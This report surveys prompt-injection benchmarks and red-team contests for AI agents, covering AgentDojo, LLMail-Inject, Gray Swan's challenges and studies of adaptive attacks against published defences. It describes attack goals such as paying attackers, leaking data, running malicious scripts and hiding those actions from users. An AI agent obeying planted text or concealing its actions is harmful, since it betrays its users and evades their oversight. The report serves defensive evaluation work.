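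Outsiders can therefore run the same tests, but only with easier attacks. This may change the results, since the researchers found that attack quality affected the ranking of models more than any other choice they examined.

### Canary Commons and harmless payloads

Small open repositories can accept contributions continuously, without running a contest. HOL's *Canary Commons* has 100 cases designed mainly for coding agents. They are meant to make an agent print a numbered marker, save it, or send it to a web address that cannot exist. The attacker's text appears in documentation, bug reports, proposed code changes, tool descriptions, tool results, add-on skills, installation instructions, or the agent's saved memory.

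HOL reviews each proposed case for safety, uniqueness, expected behaviour and reproducibility. It accepts valid cases whether they make a product look good or bad. This matters because HOL also develops HOL Guard, a tool that checks the commands an AI coding agent wants to run. According to HOL's *Guard Research*, nobody outside the organisation had validated its work as of August 2026.

Contributors cannot choose whether their case goes into the training set or the held-out set, so they cannot steer easy cases into the held-out set. Any change to an existing case requires a new version of the collection, which keeps old results comparable.

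The held-out set has a basic flaw because its 20 cases appear on the same public page as the other 80. The whole collection also uses only six underlying instructions, varied by location and format. An agent that has learned to ignore those six might pass every held-out case and still obey a different malicious instruction.

An attack's payload is the action it is meant to cause, and most of the collections above use mild payloads. Schulhoff and colleagues chose a fixed phrase so that a program could check for it and contestants would not need to produce harmful material. Numbered markers also let a tester see which of several planted texts the agent obeyed. If a test agent turns out to have access to a real network, a harmless payload limits the damage.

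Harmless payloads do much less to stop attackers, who can keep the persuasive part of a text and replace the payload, as the rewritten LLMail-Inject attacks show. Toyer and colleagues adapted three attacks from their bank game to make chatbots tell a joke they normally refused to tell. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots tested, while the other two attacks did no better than irrelevant text. Changing the payload still takes some effort, since getting chatbots to give dangerous instructions required more manual work.

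A mild payload can also distort the test. A model that would refuse to forward a password might still print a harmless marker, which would make it look more vulnerable than it is. An attack that only requests a marker also cannot test other safeguards, such as a rule that an assistant must ask before making a payment. A developer could pass nearly every case in Canary Commons by blocking anything that contains the marker's name.

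Simulating the consequences avoids some of these problems. On the fourth level of LLMail-Inject, attackers had to get the assistant to leak what looked like confidential financial information, but the company and its forecast were fictional. Building a simulated environment takes more effort than writing a marker into a text file.

### Duplicates and false contributions

A large collection may still cover few techniques. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a public dataset with about 327,000 rows, half of them injections, that covers a relatively limited range of techniques. HiddenLayer suggests that a sample of about 10,000 injections and 10,000 harmless texts is usually enough.

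One remedy is to check new entries against old ones. OpenParallax's *Adding Test Cases*, the guide to another open corpus, requires each case to differ from existing ones on at least one dimension, such as the type of attack or its sophistication. This rule is easy to apply, but contributors can easily satisfy it without adding a new technique, for example by moving the same sentence from a bug report to a tool description.

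The LLMail-Inject organisers automated the comparison for their second phase. They had a language model write several paraphrases of each sentence *s* in their blocklist. They then converted the sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The threshold for *s* was the distance to its furthest paraphrase:

θ(*s*) = max *d*(*s*, *s*ᵢ).

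The blocklist was meant to reject any new sentence within θ(*s*) of *s*. Giving each sentence its own threshold helps because some sentences can be reworded much more than others without changing their meaning. The method's guarantee covers only paraphrases produced in the same way, so a contestant who reworded an attack differently might still get through.

Contributors may also submit texts that are not attacks, as people probing the LLMail-Inject detectors did. A malicious contributor could submit ordinary emails as injections, and a detector trained on enough of these mislabelled emails might start blocking legitimate mail.

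Rerunning submissions filters out many false entries. Schulhoff and colleagues reran every leaderboard entry. About 29,000 of the LLMail-Inject texts had demonstrably made the assistant try to send a message. But reruns can reject real attacks that work only some of the time, and Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 such prompts.

Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to label whether each of the remaining LLMail-Inject texts was an attempted attack. They checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 198. The model marked about 37,700 texts as unclear, and some of those are probably attacks that resemble normal office email.

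Collections drawn from real traffic can have a different bias, toward attacks that their own scanners catch. Botsters runs a forum that AI agents can read, and publishes the posts its scanner flags as injections. An attack the scanner misses enters the collection only if someone submits it separately. A detector that misses the same attacks could therefore score very well on this data.

### Permissions and ageing targets

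Contest organisers can get permission to publish attacks before anyone submits one. Tensor Trust players agreed to a form stating that the researchers would publish their data. LLMail-Inject contestants kept ownership of their entries but gave the organisers an irrevocable right to use them, including in a public dataset. Microsoft then released the collection under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, even commercial. The dataset identifies teams only by number.

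Permission is harder to trace when someone combines existing collections. Hong and colleagues kept a source label for each prompt in their merged collection, but some labels name another merged collection or an attack method, so finding the original writer and licence may take further work.

Published attacks also stay in a collection after the models they targeted have been replaced. Contestants wrote the attacks described above for models such as GPT-3.5, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, all long since replaced. Schulhoff and colleagues call their dataset a snapshot in time because a prompt may stop working even on a later version of the same model. Hong and colleagues record the date of each test on a hosted model for the same reason.

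Replaying old attacks on new models shows which ones still work, and the families of technique from LLMail-Inject can help testers write replacements for those that don't. The dataset will receive only minor corrections, and the organisers plan to publish any future contest separately. This keeps results comparable over time, but getting new human attacks requires another contest.

### When models read the corpus

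Published attacks may end up in a model's training data, either because a developer added them or because a web crawler collected them. Abdelnabi and colleagues encourage developers to train on their data. Replaying the same attacks on a model trained on them is a weak test of its defences.

The researchers recommend splitting the data by team and by phase, so that near-copies of one attack do not appear in both training and testing. This helps only developers who respect the split. Withholding attacks, as Bazinska and colleagues did, also protects against accidental copying. Distinctive markers like those in Canary Commons could help by letting developers search their training data for copied cases.

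An agent can also encounter the attacks during ordinary work, such as summarising a repository or sorting its bug reports. GitHub Next's *Canary* describes how an injection in the title of a bug report reached an AI system that sorted such reports. The injection eventually led to a tampered release of Cline, an AI coding tool, and that release installed a second agent on developers' computers. An attack corpus is especially exposed because it invites strangers to submit attacks.

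Botsters offers agents a version of its forum in which labels mark user-written text as untrusted. Spotlighting works on a similar principle. In LLMail-Inject, more than half of the teams that faced it on the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini eventually got past it. Labels are therefore weak protection for an agent that can change files or send messages.

GitHub Next proposes a gate that screens text before a more capable agent reads it. A lightweight check catches obvious cases, and detectors with limited powers classify the rest. If an attack corpus used a gate that worked well, the gate would stop almost every genuine contribution, because those contributions are attacks. The corpus maintainers would still need people, or a model without access to tools, to review what the gate had stopped.

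## AgentDojo: an open test bed whose attacks can be replaced

A published list of attacks goes out of date as models change, and developers can train on it. AgentDojo partly addresses this by letting anyone replace the attacks. It is a set of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent does office tasks while an attacker plants text in the material the agent reads. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs released it in June 2024, and many developers have since used it to test their defences against indirect prompt injection.

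### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four environments, each with its own tools and dummy data. Each environment has user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and injection tasks, which are things the attacker wants the agent to do. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gave 629 combinations in the first version.

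| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Combinations | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments / send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a new colleague / send someone a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book a cheap, well-rated hotel / book the most expensive one |
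| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay a bill / send the attacker as much money as possible |

A test of the banking pair would run like this:

1. AgentDojo loads a simulated bank account and a folder of files.
2. The attack, which is a short program, receives the attacker's goal and returns a text. AgentDojo inserts the text into something the agent will read, such as the bill.
3. The agent tries to pay the bill, using tools that change the simulated account.
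4. One program inspects the account to see whether the agent paid the bill correctly, and another checks whether money went to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote these checks as ordinary code because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. The checks yield three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes when not under attack, the share of combinations in which it completes the user's task despite an attack, and the share in which the attacker succeeds. The first two show when a defence stops attacks by leaving the agent unable to do its users' tasks.

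Researchers can also change the defences, for example by adding a detector that screens whatever the tools return or by changing the agent's instructions, and then rerun the same combinations. One of the original defences, the tool filter, makes the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted material. An agent that has picked only a tool for reading email cannot send email, even if a message it reads contains instructions to do so. With this defence, the attacker succeeded in 7.5% of combinations against GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The tool filter cannot help when the user's task requires the tools the attacker wants, which was true of 17% of combinations.

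### Why an environment differs from a list

Debenedetti and colleagues did not want their stock attacks to become a permanent test, because a defence can easily stop a particular attack without being robust. If a benchmark consists of a thousand emails, a developer can get a good score by blocking the phrases those emails share. With an environment, a sceptic can write a different email and test it with the same mailbox, user request and success check. The researchers thought one of their own defences, which repeats the user's request after each tool result, was unlikely to withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

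An environment also lets attackers test their attacks, whereas a list gives them texts to copy. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could develop injections in AgentDojo, but judged that the benefit of a reliable public test far outweighed this risk. An attacker who can open an account with the real product can test injections there anyway.

Replacing the attacks does not fix problems with the tasks, however. The tool filter did well partly because many of AgentDojo's user tasks only involve reading. It would give less protection to an assistant that is mostly asked to send messages or make payments. Developers can therefore overfit to the tasks as well as to the attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) also found implementation bugs and flawed success measures in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks. Because the code was public, they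 could release corrected versions.

### The US government's re-test

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model, released three months earlier, was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's stock attacks, and the strongest of these succeeded against it in 11% of cases. Red teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded in 81%.

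The team developed the attacks on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks did not work merely because they were tuned to the tasks used to develop them. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about a victim's workplace.

The institute also tested repeated attempts at five injection tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. As with Claude Opus 4.5, repeated attempts helped less than would be expected if the attempts were independent, evidently because some cases were much harder than others. CAISI recommends looking at each injection task separately, partly because the consequences differ so much. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, which had a high success rate, was to download and run a malicious script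 that could give the attacker control of the user's computer.

AgentDojo did not originally include the script task. The institute's staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding what they considered priority goals for attackers, including mass theft of user data and personalised phishing emails. They published the result as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a separately maintained copy of the code. An outside group could do this in days because the environment and its checks already existed.

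### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The model attacked in the re-test had no added defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports similar attacks on 12 published defences by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

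Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to success, and uses the promising ones to propose more. The researchers used three classes of attack: gradient-based methods, which need access to a model's internal calculations; reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by trial and error; and search, in which a language model rewrites earlier candidates. For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

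They tested eight of the defences on 80 AgentDojo combinations. The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. An adaptive attack counts as successful on a combination if any of up to 800 queries worked.

| Defence | How it works | Stock attack | Adaptive search | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
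| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against injections | 5% | 96% | 73% |

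MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded 2% of the time against it, and MELON's developers had reported about 1% with GPT-4o. Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign were also tested in LLMail-Inject, where human attacks had already got past both fairly often.

The two attack columns are not strictly comparable because the adaptive attacker had many more tries, though it rarely needed all of them. Among the combinations it broke on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

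The other four defences did no better:

- RPO adds text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks, and reinforcement learning beat it on 98% of harmful requests.
- Circuit Breakers trains a model against jailbreaks, and the same class of attack succeeded every time.
- StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data. The attack made it print a chosen phrase in every case tested.
- Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test question to detect injections, and its developers had reported that it missed almost none. The attackers made the protected model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

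The automated attacker sometimes learned to raise its score without achieving the attacker's goal, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

A few defences made attacks harder. PIGuard reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 100% to 71%, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search broke 75% of combinations without a defence and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would have closed such gaps, but they did not test this.

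The study also left out an important family of defences, including the tool filter and the more elaborate CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads untrusted material. The attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen combinations, because nothing the attacker wrote could change the plan. Nasr and colleagues point out that these defences suit a limited range of tasks. The study is therefore strong evidence against the 12 defences it covers, but it does not show that every kind of defence fails.

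### A contest that paid for short attacks

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest on AgentDojo tasks, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of 40 challenges, contestants saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, submitted a text, and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell contestants whether a defence was active.

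At least one contestant solved each of the 29 challenges that the automated search also attempted, while the search solved 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it counts everyone who tried but only one run of the search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 challenges. The best of them solved 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The share of successful submissions was as misleading here as in LLMail-Inject. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with spotlighting and 28.8% without it, perhaps because contestants reused texts across the two versions or because stronger contestants submitted more often to the defended version.

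A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the fragments of words that models process). The seven contestants with the most points won between $250 and $8,000. The organisers also paid $200 for the shortest working text in each challenge, and anyone could "steal" this prize by finding a shorter one. They wanted contestants to keep looking for new solutions after their first success.

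The rule does give people a reason to continue, and a computer can apply it without judging whether an attack is original. It may also produce attacks that are easier to study. When ClusterFuzz shrinks a crashing file, engineers can more easily see which bytes matter. Contestants do similar work by hand when they trim an attack.

But it could easily fill a corpus with near-duplicates. Suppose a contestant breaks a challenge with 80 tokens. The easiest way to defend the prize is to cut a word and submit again, then cut another. A rival who finds a completely different attack of 120 tokens gets fewer points and cannot take the $200. The collection might end up with thirty versions of the first attack and none of the second, though the second would teach a defender more. LLMail-Inject's rules had the opposite effect, since a team gained nothing by solving the same sub-level twice.

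To compete on brevity, contestants also have to remove anything the text does not need against one model in one scenario, including material that might help it work against other models, work in other scenarios or pass as an ordinary email. Real attackers do not have to keep their text short. A very short text may also win by luck after many failed attempts, so the organisers would need to rerun the winners.

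Nasr and colleagues did not compare their rule with any other, so it is unclear how much it affected what people submitted. Paying for the shortest text within each technique would keep the incentive to trim while leaving room for longer attacks of other kinds, but someone would have to decide which technique each text used.

### Whether the attackers are realistic

Some developers of defences reply that these tests give attackers too much knowledge and too many tries. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that some earlier work overstates attackers' capabilities by letting them change the agent's environment at will. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injections, claims robustness only against static attacks. It treats repeated access to the defended model as an additional capability, and resistance to attackers who have it as a separate question.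 The researchers tried one adaptive attack, but it never got a first success to build on, and they sensibly did not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. They also argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, since designs leak. This reasoning is a good answer to claims that a defence is robust, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know how many of its customers will be robbed.

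Knowledge and repeated tries are separate advantages for an attacker, as He and colleagues point out, and the tries seem to matter more. Against MELON on one open model, the search succeeded on 76% of combinations without any information about the defence and on 95% when the researchers supplied a full description of it. In the original AgentDojo tests, telling the attacker the names of the user and the model raised the success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%.

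*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker, which does not know which defence is active or exactly what the user will ask. It gets six rounds of revision for each target and learns only how many times each text succeeded. A thief could learn this by counting the payments that arrive. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% for the stock attack to 28.0% for the revised one. Against another filter, DataFilter, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

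With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. These figures are far below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues recorded against PIGuard on various models. The models and tasks differed, but the smaller budget probably explains much of the gap. The objection is therefore partly right about the size of the risk, although the weaker attacker still beat defences that had looked perfect.

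Lack of access to the target can be a more serious obstacle. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, researchers from the group that built AgentDojo developed attacks on a small open model and tried them on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where fewer than 2% worked. When they developed attacks against GPT-5 itself, about 5% of runs succeeded, and over four independent attempts the best method succeeded at least once on 30% of the 80 combinations. An attacker can often get this access by subscribing to the same product as the victim. But if a company has built an agent for its own staff, the attacker would have to practise on the real target, where failed attempts might alert the company.

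*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that disputes about whether a defence works are often disputes about the attacker. Reporting how attack success changes with the number of attempts can help. *AutoPI* (2026) does this for an attacker that knows both the user's task and the planted goal, a setting it calls "deliberately permissive". Readers who think 100 attempts is unrealistic can look at the result after five.

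### How defences fare in 2026

Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared a range of defences on AgentDojo using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average, the strongest static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%.

Restrictions on what the agent may do have held up better than attempts to recognise malicious text. Ma and colleagues tested four systems of this kind. Progent and DRIFT limit the agent to actions that follow from the user's request, while CaMeL and ROPE track where information comes from and stop untrusted material from controlling sensitive actions. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. The adaptive attack raised the attack success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%, still well below the rates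 against the filters.

This protection can make agents complete fewer user tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models tested. Progent and ROPE lowered the share by at most seven percentage points, which makes them more attractive for everyday use.

The results also depend on how much the user leaves the agent to decide. An instruction to change an address to a particular street leaves little room for manipulation. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, a malicious entry can look just like a legitimate one. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything and 54.2% when it left the choice of action to outside material. Filters look for text that resembles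 an instruction, but in the open-ended cases the user has asked the agent to follow instructions it finds.

The newest models resist attacks much better on their own. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reported that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Human attacks from Gray Swan's contests, which are larger than the one described above, now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

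The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker. Sixteen AI agents work in pairs on the same target, share notes and the best texts found so far, and can make up to 320 queries between them. The researchers tested it on 100 new scenarios in which the planted goal is a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, resisted in 66% of scenarios when another copy of it ran the attack. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%, and three open models, including Kimi K3, each resisted in 1%.

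The researchers obtained these figures with the safeguards outside the Gemini models switched off. They also deliberately used harmless goals, to measure whether the models ignore planted instructions rather than whether they recognise crimes. Such goals can make a model look more vulnerable than it is, as with the markers in Canary Commons. For both reasons, the figures do not show that attackers could rob a third of Argon's users. Six attacks succeeded in a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 3.6 Flash's full safeguards on and a weaker attacker limited to 25 queries.

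One of their experiments varied the database that the attacking agents can consult, which holds strategies with examples that worked before. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stored strategies, the target resisted for the first 150 queries in 35% of scenarios. With a fixed database prepared on an older model, the figure was 34%. It fell to 5% when the attackers started with an empty database and added each new success as they went. Fresh attacks on the current target were therefore much more useful than a stored collection, at least for this strong attacker. The fixed database did help a weaker attacker, reducing resistance from 91% to 73%.

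Kurakin and colleagues also had trouble comparing their attacker with earlier ones, because most research groups withhold their code and attacking models to prevent misuse. The only openly available adaptive attack they could reproduce succeeded in two of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A small team can therefore use the same test bed as a large laboratory but still be unable to run an equally demanding test. AutoDojo, whose code is public, may narrow this gap.

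### Interpreting a low score on stock attacks

If stock attacks often succeed against an agent, the agent is unsafe, because an attacker need only copy a published text. A low success rate shows that the agent resists those texts in those tasks. This is useful because some real attackers will copy published attacks, and the stock attacks can still serve as a regression test.

The low rate may have nothing to do with the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's stock attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, yet the adaptive search still broke 75% of the combinations. Any detector paired with that model would have appeared to stop the stock attack every time. Developers should therefore publish the attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed, both with and without the defence.

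AgentDojo's main stock attack is a single template into which the program inserts each goal, so the 629 combinations are not 629 different attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero just by having a language model clean each tool's output before the agent read it. They concluded that the benchmark needed stronger attacks.

Adaptive tests have a similar limit, because they cover only attackers no stronger than those tested. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from three weaker Gemini models for the first 150 queries in all 100 scenarios, but when it attacked itself, the attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries.

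## Gray Swan's contests: open entry, restricted data

Paying people to attack current models is one way to keep a test up to date. Gray Swan, the Pittsburgh company that runs some of Anthropic's security tests, has held three large contests of this kind for AI agents since March 2025. Anyone can enter, but Gray Swan has withheld most of the successful attacks from the public.

### The 2025 agent challenge

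*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest, which lasted a month. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against agents running on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest.

Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, a medical clerk could look up the records of 100 patients but could discuss only the current user's, and contestants had to obtain another patient's. In another, a sales agent had to respect a legal price limit of $35 per vial of insulin, and contestants had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more each. Contestants either talked to the agent as its user or planted text in a tool's output. AI judges scored the results immediately, and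 experts from the British and American institutes heard appeals.

Indirect injections, which plant text for the agent to read, succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation. The overall success rate per attempt was only about 3.4%. Yet a joint winner interviewed by Croft in *Agent Red-Teaming* found indirect injections much harder than direct attacks. Both can be true if mainly skilled contestants attempted the injections, so a contest's success rates are a poor guide to how difficult an attack is.

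### What the prizes rewarded

Half of the $171,800 in prizes in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* went to the people with the most successes. Each person could score only once for each of the 968 combinations of model and scenario (22 models and 44 scenarios). Rewording an attack that had already worked on a target therefore added nothing to a person's score, but using it on another model could.

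At least four people tied for first place with 924 successes. That is exactly 21 × 44, so they probably broke every scenario on 21 of the models. The winner Croft interviewed looked for general approaches that worked on every model. In one scenario, such an approach failed only on the Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. The contestant spent hours rewording it, then tried a different idea, which worked within ten minutes. The scoring rule gave contestants a reason to look for a second idea only when the first one failed on some model.

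Gray Swan broke ties by speed, and another successful contestant called the contest a race and described the resulting prompts as "not best practice". This suggests the collection contains many attacks that were just good enough to score.

A further $45,000 was shared equally among up to 15,000 successes in each of three periods, so each paid success earned at least a dollar. Other prizes went to newcomers and to the first person to break all of a week's new scenarios on a given model. None of these prizes rewarded new techniques as such, and none rewarded short texts, as the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo tasks did.

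Gray Swan paid $500 each to the 20 people who found the most over-refusals, meaning harmless requests that an agent wrongly refused. For this one small category, it required each person's entries to differ meaningfully from one another. Applying that rule to 62,000 successful attacks would have taken far more judging.

The rules also required contestants to write their attacks by hand, but the joint winner told Croft that Claude had written one successful prompt of more than 4,000 words on request. The collection therefore probably contains a fair amount of text written by models.

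### A private benchmark and public tactics

Zou and colleagues turned the successful attacks into a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming). They filtered the attacks with a stricter AI judge, then took up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This produced 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so at least 828 of the 968 combinations had all five.

They ran the attacks on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models.

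Gray Swan kept the benchmark private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from overfitting to it. But its rules banned contestants from sharing their methods only until 6 May, 30 days after the contest ended. On 8 May, one contestant explained several methods in a public thread, and Croft's article on Gray Swan's own site reprinted parts of it alongside detailed examples from the joint winner. Attackers could therefore study some of the best techniques, while most defenders could not download the benchmark to test how well their own agents resisted them.

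### The indirect injection contest

The second contest, which supplied the inbox example at the start of this report, was smaller and narrower. Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 that 464 participants, competing for $40,000, made 271,588 attempts over three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use office and household tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8). The contest tested 13 models, most of them now superseded, and success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

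An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Most scenarios used a separate judge for each requirement. As in the inbox example, a program (the tool judge) checked the action, and a language model (the prompt judge) scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The prompt judge was not given the planted text, which should make it harder for an attacker to manipulate the judge as well. An attack passed if every score exceeded 7, a threshold the organisers chose from experience and did not tune on this data.

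Requiring concealment lowers the reported rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported 8.5% (0.16 × 0.53). Opus 4.5 passed the second judge in only 23.7% of such cases, so its reported 0.5% corresponds to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone whose agent has paid a thief, whether or not the agent mentions the payment.

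The organisers also tried to stop contestants from picking models by reputation. Each participant saw the models under random names, listed alphabetically, and the first name on the list was the default. This seems to have worked fairly well, since most models drew attacks from 130 to 160 people each. The number of attempts still varied, with 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5.

The organisers computed a short fingerprint of each text and discarded repeats with the same fingerprint, model and scenario. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, so this method removes only exact copies. A text used against all 13 models counts 13 times.

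Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text, because contestants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off any filters outside the model. But the rates include contestants' failed experiments, so an attacker who already has a text that works will do much better. When the organisers reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model.

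### Which attacks transferred

For the transfer experiments, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on every contest model that could handle the scenario, and on two other models.

How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks taken from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the 276 attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in the first contest. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, one of that contest's organisers put its transfer rates at 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

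Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation may be that contestants could develop a text on weak models and then try it on strong ones, where only the most effective texts would have worked. Under either explanation, a few dozen attacks on the most resistant model can be more useful to a tester than hundreds on a weak one, though they would also be the most useful to a criminal.

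The 2,679 attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5, but these overall transfer rates need careful interpretation. In the set, 344 attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5, so it consists largely of attacks that had beaten weaker models. Each model was also tested on the attacks that had originally beaten it. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 produced at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against it, and without them the success rate falls to about 1.7% or less.

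### Who receives the attacks

Gray Swan divided the results of the second contest among four groups.

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | The scenarios, judges and testing software; 95 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL; general descriptions of the strategies |
| Each partner company | All attacks on its own models and on the open models |
| UK AISI and the US institute CAISI | The full contest data |
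| Other researchers and developers | An evaluation on the full benchmark, on request |

The 95 public attacks are the ones that failed on every closed model, meaning one that can't be downloaded. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, explains that this makes them safe to publish "without compromising proprietary systems". Publishing only these attacks protects customers of the companies that took part, but not people who run agents on Qwen. Companies may be more willing to submit their models to a contest on these terms.

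The screening was also fairly weak. The organisers tested each attack only once on each model, so an attack that works on a closed model 10% of the time would have a 90% chance of appearing harmless to that model.

Partner companies can use their share of the attacks to train defences, and Gray Swan relies on the attacks each company does not receive to keep the benchmark useful for testing that company's models. According to the published counts, 337 of the 2,679 benchmark attacks came from Anthropic's models and 957 came from the four open models. Anthropic was therefore entitled to 1,294 attacks, or 48% of the total. By the same calculation, OpenAI was entitled to 46%.

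The remaining half is less independent than it looks. One template accounts for 63 successful attacks, which differ only slightly and together worked on nine models. A company that trains its models on the copies aimed at them will also make those models more resistant to the copies it has not seen. The LLMail-Inject organisers recommended splitting their data by team for this reason, and splitting by contributor would help here too.

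The two institutes can check the results without relying on the companies. CAISI will use the data to advise on future contests and improve its own security tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI also helped design the analysis, so it is not a complete outsider.

### The cost to independent researchers

Researchers outside these organisations can write their own attacks and run them in Gray Swan's scenarios, as they can in AgentDojo. A university group can also test a new defence on the 95 public attacks, but Gray Swan chose those because they failed on the better models. Stopping all 95 would not show how the defence would do against the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5.

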